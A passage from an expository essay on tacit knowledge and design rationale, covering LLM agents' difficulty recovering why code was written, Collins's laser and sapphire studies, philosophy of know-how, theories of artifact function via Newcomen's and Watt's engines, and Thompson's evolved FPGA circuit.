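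Agents recover reasons poorly from code alone. Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, gave four models the code changes behind 30 documented decisions, together with the programmers' short messages. A manual review found that the best model usually described what had changed but often left out why. In one case it listed the classes involved in moving a calculation but missed the locking problem that had prompted the move. Karan and colleagues blame the input, because the reasons were usually in discussions the models did not see. When Sun and colleagues gave a model such discussions, it found 93% of the sentences that stated a goal, need or alternative, though about half of the sentences it picked were irrelevant.

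Tests that ask models about whole programs give conflicting results on design rationale. Questions about it were among the hardest in *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) and among the best answered in *DeepRepoQA* (2026). The tests use different questions, and a model can offer a plausible reason that the designers never had. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real questions from developers and graded the models' answers against ones the developers had accepted. The best of 20 models, since superseded, scored 62.7%. Some wrong answers resembled B's proposals in that they recommended rewriting central code when changing a setting would have been enough.

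*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Naur's third ability. Agents wrote a program and then extended it several times, starting each round with the existing files and a new specification but without the earlier conversation. In 77% of runs, more and more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Human projects deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. Instructing the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline. The agents had no record of the reasons behind the existing code, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped. The most successful model also produced the least deteriorated code, and newer models may do better still.

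With generated code, there may be no human theory to revive. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, observes that Naur's remedies, consulting the original team or solving the problem afresh, depend on people having had a theory or forming one as they work. If an AI system rewrites the program, the new text takes little effort to produce, but people understand it no better than the old one. Storey is more hopeful and suggests that a team might rebuild its understanding by having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or design elements. Neither Ginac nor Storey has tested the idea, and the result probably depends on how many design decisions people make themselves.

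## What could not be written down: lasers and sapphire

Naur thought that no document could pass on a program's theory, but we cannot tell from his cases whether the missing knowledge was impossible to write down or just had not been written down. The British sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar problem among physicists. It is easier to tell whether they have learned what they need, because their laser either works or doesn't.

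### Seven laboratories and a new laser

In the late 1960s, many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressures to get more power. Such a laser needs an electric discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this for carbon dioxide lasers by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The laboratory announced this design as the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser early in 1970. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

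*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reports on seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to in the summer of 1971. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Of the 12 main transfers of information he traced, four involved somebody working at the other laboratory for a time. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

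The papers left out details such as where to put a capacitor. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood this large, heavy component on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The lead was then so long that its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

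The instructions for the electrodes were more precise than necessary. The laboratory that had designed one version passed on equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found them impossible to make, and Collins estimates that it could have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had made working electrodes by filing the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had made them from lengths of aluminium banister rail.

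Some scientists deliberately withheld information from universities they saw as competitors. They answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask learned little. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

The study is therefore weaker evidence about the limits of writing than it may seem. In 2021, Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information and that nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory with a working laser. But in his 1974 paper, he wrote that the early articles were little more than claims to have been first, and he counted phone calls as useful contact. He also mentioned an American university that was trying to build a laser from a later article with scale drawings,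 photographs and part numbers. It had begun by phoning the authors to check the tolerances, and Collins did not yet know whether it would succeed. In a later book, quoted at length in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, he says that even papers this detailed were not enough. Even so, readers could have learned where to put the capacitor from a single sentence.

Someone first had to know that the capacitor's position mattered, and the people with working lasers often didn't. One builder had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Collins later wrote that scientists who copied existing designs got the short lead right without knowing why. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that this isn't knowledge of any kind, since the short lead was a by-product of copying. That seems right. These scientists had a working laser but did not know how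 to change it safely, and might have ruined it by moving the capacitor to make room on the bench.

### The quality factor of sapphire

Collins's second case is the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A material's Q indicates how slowly its vibrations die away; a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists building gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, and sapphire looked like the best material because Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature for about 20 years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

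To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to follow the vibration as it fades, which takes about 20 minutes with a good crystal. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp above it or the remaining air lowers the reading, while hardly anything raises it by accident. A low reading can therefore be due to a poor crystal or poor technique.

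In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he said was very good. The Glasgow group tried 20 suspensions over three weeks and never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he brought another piece, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of over 100 million. A crystal grown in America gave a similar result. Later, one of the Glasgow physicists repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

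Some of what Checkhov taught them was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, said that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, but readers could easily assume the artist had shortened the thread to simplify the drawing. In fact, Checkhov used threads as short as possible, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy.

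The Glasgow physicists could not learn from the book how much grease to use. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One of them told Collins he judged the amount by the band of grease that a thicker thread had left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him, found that only some of them had the right sort of skin, and began to record in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

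The group's leader said they mainly learned patience. In the past, they had tended to believe a Q if several runs in one morning gave the same value. Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes, before he believed such a result. He also halved the two and a half hours the Glasgow group had spent pumping air out of the chamber before every run, by accepting a worse vacuum until the final measurement. He replaced their steel piano wire with fine silk, which was less sensitive to the exact design of the clamp.

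Patience only makes sense if the high value is believed to be real. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed it was, although they had not seen a high reading there. They trusted the Russians because of how carefully they worked, and they kept that trust through months of failure, including the mix-up over the crystal. Collins thinks they would not have kept trying for so long without it.

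In July 1999, however, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication using tungsten wire, so contact with Moscow was not the only route. The successful Glasgow run also used a different crystal from the failed ones, so Checkhov's teaching doesn't account for the whole improvement.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unsaid

The general idea behind these studies comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, like one of Naur's, was our ability to recognise faces. Researchers call such knowledge tacit, meaning that people use it but have not stated it, or cannot state it, in words or rules. Thornton notes that Polanyi's slogan leaves it unclear whether we just can't tell everything at once or can never tell some things.

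Collins had not heard of Polanyi until a referee pointed out that the laser paper was about tacit knowledge. He came to think the term covered several different things, and his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why people don't state it.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people happen to deal with each other. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that a fact matters or that the other person doesn't know it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was of this kind and that people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. The position of the capacitor is an example. The sapphire case is similar. In 2001, Collins sorted what Glasgow had learned about the vacuum, thread, clamp and grease into four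 categories, and Amidon's *Troubling the Tacit* (2022) lists close equivalents of all four among the later book's forms of relational knowledge. So by Collins's own classification, his two best-known cases are mostly about knowledge that somebody could have written down.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, doubts that relational knowledge is tacit at all, because if one person knows a fact and doesn't tell another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is just ignorant. This is a fair description of a secret, but it fits less well when an expert has a useful habit without realising that it is important. Collins answers that relational knowledge looks and feels like the other kinds of tacit knowledge to someone trying to acquire it, because they need contact with a person who has it.

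People hold somatic tacit knowledge in their bodies and brains. According to Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle, a leaning rider should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. No human can ride by calculating this, though a robot with faster reactions might. An engineering example is filing an electrode to match a template. Someone could in principle specify the angle and pressure of every stroke for a machine, but an apprentice who read the specification would still have to practise. This may be why Amidon reads Collins as saying that nobody can make somatic knowledge explicit, although Collins himself says it is possible in principle.

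Collective tacit knowledge comes from taking part in a society or group. Balancing a bicycle is much the same everywhere, but riding in traffic means knowing how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the conventions differ between London and Delhi. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that they can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Engineers face a similar question when they decide whether a small blemish on a casing counts as a defect, because the answer depends on what colleagues and customers accept, which changes over time. Collins believes that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he doesn't rule out that some genius will one day explain it.

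### Would enough effort make everything explicit?

Some writers think the limits are mainly a matter of effort. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered economists a sceptical guide to tacit knowledge and broadened the definition of what people can codify. Taber applies a similar thought to Collins's strongest category. If people can pick up the cues for how to behave in a social situation, somebody could in principle identify those cues, write them down and program them into a machine.

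An example from Amidon's own research supports the optimists. He filmed firefighters searching a building in a training exercise. The crew repeatedly stopped for 5 to 30 seconds, but they remembered moving continuously and couldn't explain the pauses. When Amidon added the sound, he found that they had stopped each time the commander came on the radio. The crew then told him that they couldn't hear the radio while they worked. With the right recording, they could say what they had been unable to say before. But they had also guessed, without being told, that the commander meant to replace them with a fresh crew, a guess Amidon attributes to collective knowledge.

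The opposing argument is that instructions always depend on some skill they don't contain. In his laser paper, Collins gives the example of a pupil learning algebra, who must know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, and on Tuesday as on Monday, but that a capital *X* may mean something else. A full list of such rules would never end. He later took a related example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Told to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2, a perverse reader might write 82, 822, 8222, appending the digit each time, which is also adding 2 in a sense. Forbidding this with another rule leads to the endless regress that Ryle described. Collins concludes that rules can never include all the rules for applying them, and that people fill the gap with what they share as members of a society.

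Thornton thinks this misreads Wittgenstein. An explanation isn't incomplete just because somebody could misunderstand it, and "add 2" tells ordinary readers exactly what to do. But those readers have already learned arithmetic from other people, so this reply is compatible with much of what Collins says. The argument about rules shows that no document will work for a reader with no training, but not that any particular fact about a laser or a compiler must stay unwritten. A team handing over a system can usually count on its successors having years of training, and needs to know what they still lack.

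*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the idea of collective knowledge. It argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting with each other, which doesn't require any knowledge that belongs to the group as a whole. In 2001, Collins also wrote that people can pass on abilities like speaking a native language only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write fluently from large amounts of text, without growing up in any society. This weakens his claim about how such an ability can spread, but it doesn't show that people can make the ability explicit. As with software that recognises faces, nobody wrote the rules down, and nobody can yet extract a full set of them from the models.

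### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Ryle, whose work Naur drew on, held that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, deny this, partly on linguistic grounds. Someone who knows where to find a spanner knows, of some place, that they can find one there. "Know how to" seems to work the same way, so someone who knows how to ride a bicycle would know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. Stanley and Williamson add that the person must grasp this fact in a practical way. Otherwise, anyone who watched a cyclist and thought "that is a way for me to ride" would know how to ride.

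Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a manual can teach every skill. A person may know a fact that they can express only by demonstrating it. When Checkhov greased a thread, he could have said "this is the right amount", which would have been true but useless to someone who couldn't see the thread.

Bzdak, in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, argues against Stanley and Williamson using the case of Henry M., a patient with severe amnesia who could acquire and keep new skills but not new factual knowledge. Stanley and Williamson could reply that he knew the relevant facts but could not report them. But then "knowing that" would include facts a person cannot put into words, and their theory would give little reason to expect that a retiring expert's skill can be written down. The philosophical question remains open. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, rejected the theory outright,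 and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes alternatives that philosophers on both sides have since proposed.

### What better records can fix

For people who maintain a complex system, knowing why something is unsaid is more useful than knowing whether it is tacit. Better records can close relational gaps. Collins suggests that scientific papers should report how hard a result was to get. His invented example mentions 17 months of work and about 165 runs before the first success, and then around seven runs for each new sample. From a few lines like these, the Glasgow group would have learned not to give up after a morning. They wouldn't have learned how much grease to use, but a photograph or video might have helped with that.

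Experts don't notice much of what they do, so it is hard to know what to record. Collins found that the importance of many details became clear only when the two groups worked together. Watching a newcomer use the existing documents, and recording what they get wrong, should therefore help. It won't help with secrets, which people will keep as long as they gain from doing so.

Laboratories can also avoid the problem by buying a finished device. Two Canadian firms acquired rights to make TEA lasers, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. The buyer can use the beam without learning how the laser produces it, but depends on someone else to repair the laser when it breaks.

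Collective knowledge is harder to secure, because people must still judge whether a new case meets a written standard. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply to Cowan and his colleagues that knowledge loses some of its original character when people codify it, and that codification isn't always progress. Commoncog's example is Toyota's production system. Its creator, Taiichi Ohno, described it in a book, but competitors could not reproduce it from the book, or even by hiring Toyota's experts, whereas new employees at Toyota soon pick it up. Competitors may have failed for other reasons, such as managers who didn't want to change. But if the knowledge does lie in how people work together, hiring one expert will transfer little of it. New people would have to work on real problems with the existing team before its old members leave.

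## Function, structure and reasons for a design: Newcomen's steam engine

A laboratory that buys a finished laser knows its purpose but may know few of its details. In *Technological Explanations*, Peter Kroes (1998), a philosopher of technology at Delft, argues that a machine's purpose cannot be deduced from even a complete knowledge of its physical details, nor the details from the purpose. He tried to derive each from the other for the steam engine that Thomas Newcomen invented, which mine owners began to use in about 1712.

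### The engine, described twice

In physical terms, a coal fire heats water in a closed vessel and turns some of it into steam, which takes up well over a thousand times as much space. A pipe leads from the vessel to the bottom of an upright metal tube that is open at the top. A close-fitting disc slides up and down inside the tube. A chain joins the disc to one end of a rocking beam, and long rods hang from the other end. The rods are the heavier load, so when steam flows in under the disc, the rods sink and the disc rises. The pipe then closes, and cold water sprays into the tube. The steam condenses and leaves a partial vacuum, and the air above pushes the disc down with up to about one kilogram of force on each square centimetre. If the disc were half a metre across and the vacuum perfect, the push would be nearly two tonnes. This tips the beam and raises the rods. When the disc reaches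 the bottom, the pipe opens and the cycle starts again.

A mine owner would describe the engine differently. It repeatedly pulls up the rods of the pump that lifts water out of the mine. The boiler makes steam so that the engine can condense it. The cold spray creates the vacuum, the cylinder and piston (the tube and disc) turn the vacuum into a pull, and the beam carries the pull to the pump. According to Kroes, driving pumps remained the engine's main function until the end of the eighteenth century. Even when the engineer John Smeaton used such engines to raise coal or blow air into furnaces, they only pumped water up to a reservoir, from which it ran down and turned a waterwheel.

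Engineers understood these steps early on. Mårten Triewald, who published a description of the engine in 1734, could trace the whole process from the fire to the moving beam. But he thought that steam was "nothing but moist air" and that the cold water made it shrink. Ordinary air loses only about a fifth of its volume when it cools from the boiling point of water to room temperature, so an engine full of hot air would have had a very short stroke. Triewald understood the engine at the level of boiler, valve and piston, but he was wrong about the steam.

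### From physics to purpose and back

A technical artifact is a physical object or program that someone made to serve a purpose. Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, argue that such things have a dual nature. An engine is a physical structure, which one can describe without mentioning anyone's aims. It also has a function, which makes sense only in relation to people's aims. Neither description is complete without the other. (Kroes and Meijers had physical products in mind and regarded computer programs as a mixed case, because these also resemble social creations such as laws.)

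From the relevant physical facts, such as atmospheric pressure, together with the engine's complete design and the opening and closing of its valves, one can deduce that the engine moves the pump rods up and down, but not that it is *for* moving them. Words like "piston" and "valve" already refer to purposes, but Kroes thinks one could in principle replace them with descriptions of shapes and materials. The moon's motion causes the tides, but nobody concludes that its function is to produce them. And if the owner connected the beam to a flywheel and drove spinning machines with it, the engine would have a new function, although the explanation of the beam's motion would be exactly the same.

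An engine's purpose doesn't determine its structure either. An engine for driving a mine pump must deliver a certain up-and-down motion, so its purpose implies some specifications, but different machines could meet them, including a waterwheel with a crank. Kroes also notes that an object can have all the properties S₁ to Sₙ that function F implies without having function F. For example, a working replica in a museum could move in exactly the right way, although its purpose is to show visitors how the engine worked.

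A machine's structure is good evidence of its function, though not proof. Kroes himself points out that archaeologists often work out what a stone tool was for by asking which use would explain its shape. Physics also rules out most purposes, since nobody could use a Newcomen engine as a telescope. Polanyi therefore went too far when he wrote that even a full scientific account of the physical object would leave us ignorant of the machine.

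### De Ridder's division of the problem

Kroes tried to connect the engine's structure to its function with rules of action. If running the engine causes the rods to move, then a person who wants the rods to move should run the engine. The engine is then a means to that person's end, and so it has a function. De Ridder (2006) replies in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* that this gives everything far too many functions. A rock musician who wants to smash a loudspeaker can use an electric guitar, but smashing loudspeakers isn't the guitar's function.

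In De Ridder's view, Kroes was trying to answer two questions with material that could answer only one. The first is what makes it correct to say that the engine is for pumping. The answer must mention designers, users or history, because a thing considered in isolation has no purpose. The second is how the engine's structure enables it to pump, which an ordinary causal explanation is enough to answer. A mine owner may know what the engine is for without knowing how it works, and an engineer who came across an abandoned engine could explain how all its parts move without knowing that it had once drained a mine.

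De Ridder describes two ways to give the causal explanation. The top-down way is to break pumping into simpler behaviours, such as making steam and creating a vacuum, and identify the part responsible for each. The bottom-up way is to start with the parts and their materials and show how their combined behaviour produces pumping. He thinks an explanation purely in terms of behaviours can be good even if it leaves out the materials.

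What a thing is for is still connected to what it can do. Evidence that it can do a job supports the claim that it is for that job, and intending to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks does not make the result a spacecraft. The connection also matters when something breaks, because a mechanic must know how the engine was supposed to work to find the fault.

De Ridder's account seems better than Kroes's rules of action. De Ridder accepts that nobody can deduce function from structure, but explains why without requiring a special kind of explanation for technology.

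### What makes pumping the engine's function?

De Ridder's account needs a separate theory of function, which should also make sense of breakdowns. Suppose the seal round the piston leaks, so that air gets in and no vacuum forms. Physically, a leaky seal is no worse than a tight one, so calling it faulty requires a standard for what it ought to do. A record of the engine's inputs and outputs can't provide this standard. Kroes and Meijers (2002) point out in *Reply to Critics* that if whatever a device does counts as its function, it can never malfunction.

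In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins argues that a part's function is its causal role, meaning something it can do that helps explain what the whole system can do. The cold spray's function is to condense steam, because that is how it helps the engine lift the rods. The spray also makes a noise, but this is not one of its functions because it doesn't help explain how the engine lifts the rods. The engine as a whole has a function only as part of a larger system, such as a mine's drainage.

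On this theory, a seal that cannot keep air out does not have the function of keeping air out, so it can't be failing to perform that function. Cummins accepts that people often use "function" to mean what a designer intended. He sets this use aside because he is mainly interested in things like brains and societies, which have no designer. One could partly repair the theory by calling a seal faulty if it works only with unusual help, such as an attendant who keeps pouring on extra water. But that wouldn't cover a piston that has broken in two.

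Other theories define a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is to do X if it is there because it does X. Cummins objected that this "because" needs explaining as much as "function" does. Ruth Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, explains the "because" by saying that an artifact's function is the effect for which people copied earlier artifacts of the same kind. An engine from 1740 is for pumping if people built it because earlier ones had drained mines. It keeps this function when its seal leaks, so the theory can account for malfunction.

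The function of the 1712 engine is harder to explain with Millikan's theory, because the engine was not a copy. She says a new device can derive its function from its maker's intention, so the first engine was for pumping because Newcomen meant it to pump. The theories also differ over the flywheel. By Cummins's test, the engine functions as a source of rotary motion as soon as someone connects it to a flywheel, but by the test of copying alone, it gains that function only when people start to build more engines because earlier ones turned machinery well.

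Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, whose theory De Ridder adopts, begin with use plans. A use plan is a series of actions toward a goal, at least one of which involves handling the artifact. For the engine, the plan includes lighting the fire and working the valves, and the goal is a dry mine. Someone is justified in saying that the engine's function is to drive pumps if they meet the first two of these conditions and the plan's developers meet the third:

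- They believe that the engine can drive pumps when people follow the plan, and that this ability would help to explain the plan's success.
- They can justify these beliefs, for example by testimony, experience or an engineering explanation.
- The people who developed the plan chose the engine for this ability and deliberately told others about the plan.

A mine owner can rely on the builder's word that the engine can pump, while the builder needs tests or an explanation. If the seal leaks and the owner doesn't know, his belief is still justified and he can still say that the engine is for pumping. Once he discovers the leak, he no longer believes that the engine can pump, so he no longer meets the condition. De Ridder therefore changes it so that it is enough to believe that the engine *should* be able to pump, given what its designers told people about it. This deals with the leak but makes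 the theory depend heavily on designers' competence and honesty. De Ridder accepts this and thinks that we are usually right to trust them.

### Watt's separate condenser

James Watt's early engines also drove mine pumps, so they had the same function as Newcomen's. But they had an extra vessel, which their function doesn't explain.

Watt was an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow when he repaired a model Newcomen engine in the winter of 1763–64 and noticed how much steam it used. The cold spray condensed the steam but also cooled the cylinder. On the next stroke, a lot of fresh steam condensed against the cold metal instead of helping to raise the piston. In 1765, Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel connected to the cylinder. He could then keep the vessel cold and the cylinder hot all the time.

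In this mechanism, steam flows into the cold vessel and condenses there, which lowers the pressure in the cylinder and lets the piston come down. The reason for the design is that condensing steam inside the cylinder wastes coal. A mechanic who knew only the mechanism could find a stuck valve or a leak, but he might also decide that the extra vessel was unnecessary and go back to spraying water into the cylinder. The engine would still pump, but it would burn much more coal.

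Someone who knows the reason can look for other ways to keep the cylinder hot. Watt's 1769 patent included wrapping it in wood or surrounding it with steam. But one also has to understand the mechanism to foresee that air and water will collect in the condenser and soon spoil the vacuum. Watt added a pump to remove them.

Knowing the reason also helps someone judge where the design is worth having. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal they saved compared with a Newcomen engine. This was a good bargain in Cornwall, where coal was expensive because it came by sea. It was less attractive at coal mines with plenty of coal too poor to sell, and many of these mines kept their Newcomen engines for decades.

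Neither Newcomen nor Watt could have known how efficient a steam engine could be. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the limit depends on the temperatures between which the engine works, and physicists reconciled his result with the conservation of energy only around 1850. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*c and *T*h are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is about 19%. Newcomen's engines achieved about 1%. Watt didn't need this theory to see that repeatedly cooling the cylinder was wasteful. But without it, engineers could not know how much more they could improve their engines, or that only hotter steam or a colder condenser could raise the limit.

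### Whose purposes count?

Some critics think that two descriptions are too few. Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, points out that artifacts have physical, chemical and structural characteristics, as well as intentions, uses and adaptations. Kroes and Meijers answer that every property either involves people's intentions or doesn't, and that this division is the fundamental one. This classification is reasonable, but it groups very different things together. The engine drains the mine, and its condenser saves coal. Both are facts about purposes, but a person can easily know one without the other.

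Philosophers also disagree about whether designers' intentions deserve a special role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beth Preston thinks they don't, because people get their intentions from the culture around them. For example, someone can intend to put a plate under a pot only where people have both plates and potted plants. She uses the history of copying to establish what an artifact is supposed to do, and Cummins's theory to account for its other uses.

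Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of Post-it notes, whose inventor was trying to make a very strong adhesive. Newcomen's cold spray may also have begun as an accident. In Triewald's account, Newcomen was cooling the cylinder from outside when water leaked in through a flaw in the metal and brought the piston down with unexpected force. If the story is true, Newcomen did not plan the effect, but his intention still mattered because he recognised the effect's value and chose to keep it.

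Copying alone cannot account for every function. The first zip fastener was for joining two edges of cloth, though it was not a copy of an earlier one, and amulets are for warding off evil, though none has ever done so. Artiga therefore combines the two approaches. An effect is clearly an artifact's function when people intend the artifact to have that effect and have copied it because of that effect. If only one of these conditions holds, the effect is a marginal function. This covers the examples well, but it is odd to call pumping a marginal function of the first Newcomen engine, which someone built for that purpose.

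Engineers can also make artifacts that no person intended in detail. For example, a computer can generate many variants of a circuit, keep those that perform best, and vary them again until one does the job. All the theories can give the finished circuit a function, because someone chose the job and people use the circuit for it, but they differ on its components. For Cummins, a component has a function if it helps to explain what the circuit can do, whether or not anyone planned it. On a theory based on selection, a component could have a function because the search kept circuits in which it had a useful effect. But the search may also have kept useless components because they shared a circuit with useful ones. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, tests can justify people's beliefs about the whole circuit, but there is no basis for giving the individual components functions, because nobody chose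 them for their abilities.

The difference matters for repair. A mechanic can compare a broken steam engine with what its designer meant each part to do. No such account exists for the parts of the evolved circuit. An engineer could compare a broken circuit with a working copy, or change one component at a time and see what else changes.

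## A working circuit nobody designed: Thompson's evolved chip

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a circuit of this kind and studied it by changing one thing after another. As he describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, he used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can change by writing new settings into its memory. The chip had 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell took signals from its four neighbours and combined them using a simple logical rule such as AND or OR. In each direction, it could send out either the result or a signal from another neighbour. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, where 1,800 bits specified a complete circuit.

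The circuit had to distinguish two tones. Its input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high, at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second (1 kHz or 10 kHz). Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. An engineer would normally count the ticks of a clock, or add a resistor and a slowly charging capacitor like those in Harter's compressor timer. Thompson allowed neither. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, and one cycle of the input lasts around 100,000 times as long, so many people thought the task was impossible.

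The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and measured the output voltage. The score was the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, adjusted to give zero to a circuit that just copied its input. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of strings that the program picked at random, favouring high scorers. The program often spliced two parents together, and it flipped 2.7 bits per string on average.

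None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best of them put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson wrote that some of the waveforms along the way would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100, and he took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

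Thompson had chosen the chip, the task and the scoring, but nobody had chosen anything inside the 10 by 10 square. The scoring took some thought, because earlier experiments that checked only whether the output counted as a logical 1 had failed.

The waveforms looked absurd because engineers treat each cell as a logic gate, whose output is either 0 or 1. Physically, a cell is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output usually ends up fully low or fully high. Engineers can ignore the voltages in between only if they follow certain rules, such as letting a signal loop back to where it started only at set moments, like the ticks of a clock. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the search could keep any behaviour of the transistors that raised the score.

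### Clamping, heating and moving the circuit

Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, held each one at a constant 0 or 1, which he calls clamping, and kept the change if performance did not suffer. Some cells had so little influence that the program did not detect the effect of clamping one of them, although clamping several noticeably hurt performance. For these cells, he watched an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change. He ended up with 32 cells that the circuit needed.

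Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, badly damaged performance, although none of its neighbours used its result. The wiring diagram cannot explain these effects. Thompson suggested that the cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

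Thompson also changed the temperature. The chip's case was at about 31°C during evolution, give or take five degrees. At that temperature, the output was a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 for any below 1.6 kHz, with rapid switching in between. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the circuit as working only at the temperature of the laboratory. This is an exaggeration, since the circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range that occurred during evolution and only slightly worse somewhat beyond it.

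Finally, Thompson loaded the last generation of strings into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's performance fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. The 1,800-bit string therefore doesn't fully describe the circuit, because it produces a slightly different one in each place it is loaded.

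### A stopwatch with no moving parts

Thompson and a colleague, Layzell, later investigated how the circuit told the tones apart. They found that its output changes only just after the input drops from high to low, and that the direction of the change depends on how long the input was high. Each pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the 1 kHz tone and 50 in the 10 kHz tone. A single pulse is enough, and the length of the gaps between pulses makes no difference, so the circuit doesn't respond to frequency as such. It should therefore mistake a train of 50-microsecond pulses for the 10 kHz tone even if there are only 1,000 of them a second. Someone who knew only that the circuit "tells 1 kHz from 10 kHz" would predict the wrong output for that train.

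To trace the mechanism, Thompson and Layzell assumed for the moment that the cells were ordinary logic gates and drew a diagram with three parts, A, B and C, each containing loops. When the input goes high, it forces one gate after another in A and B to a fixed value, much as an AND gate must give 0 when any of its inputs is 0. Within 20 nanoseconds, A and B stop changing. C, which supplies the output, is also static. When the input drops, the gates are free to change again and A starts to oscillate. The first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation depend on how long the input was high, and B and C convert the difference into a steady high or low output.

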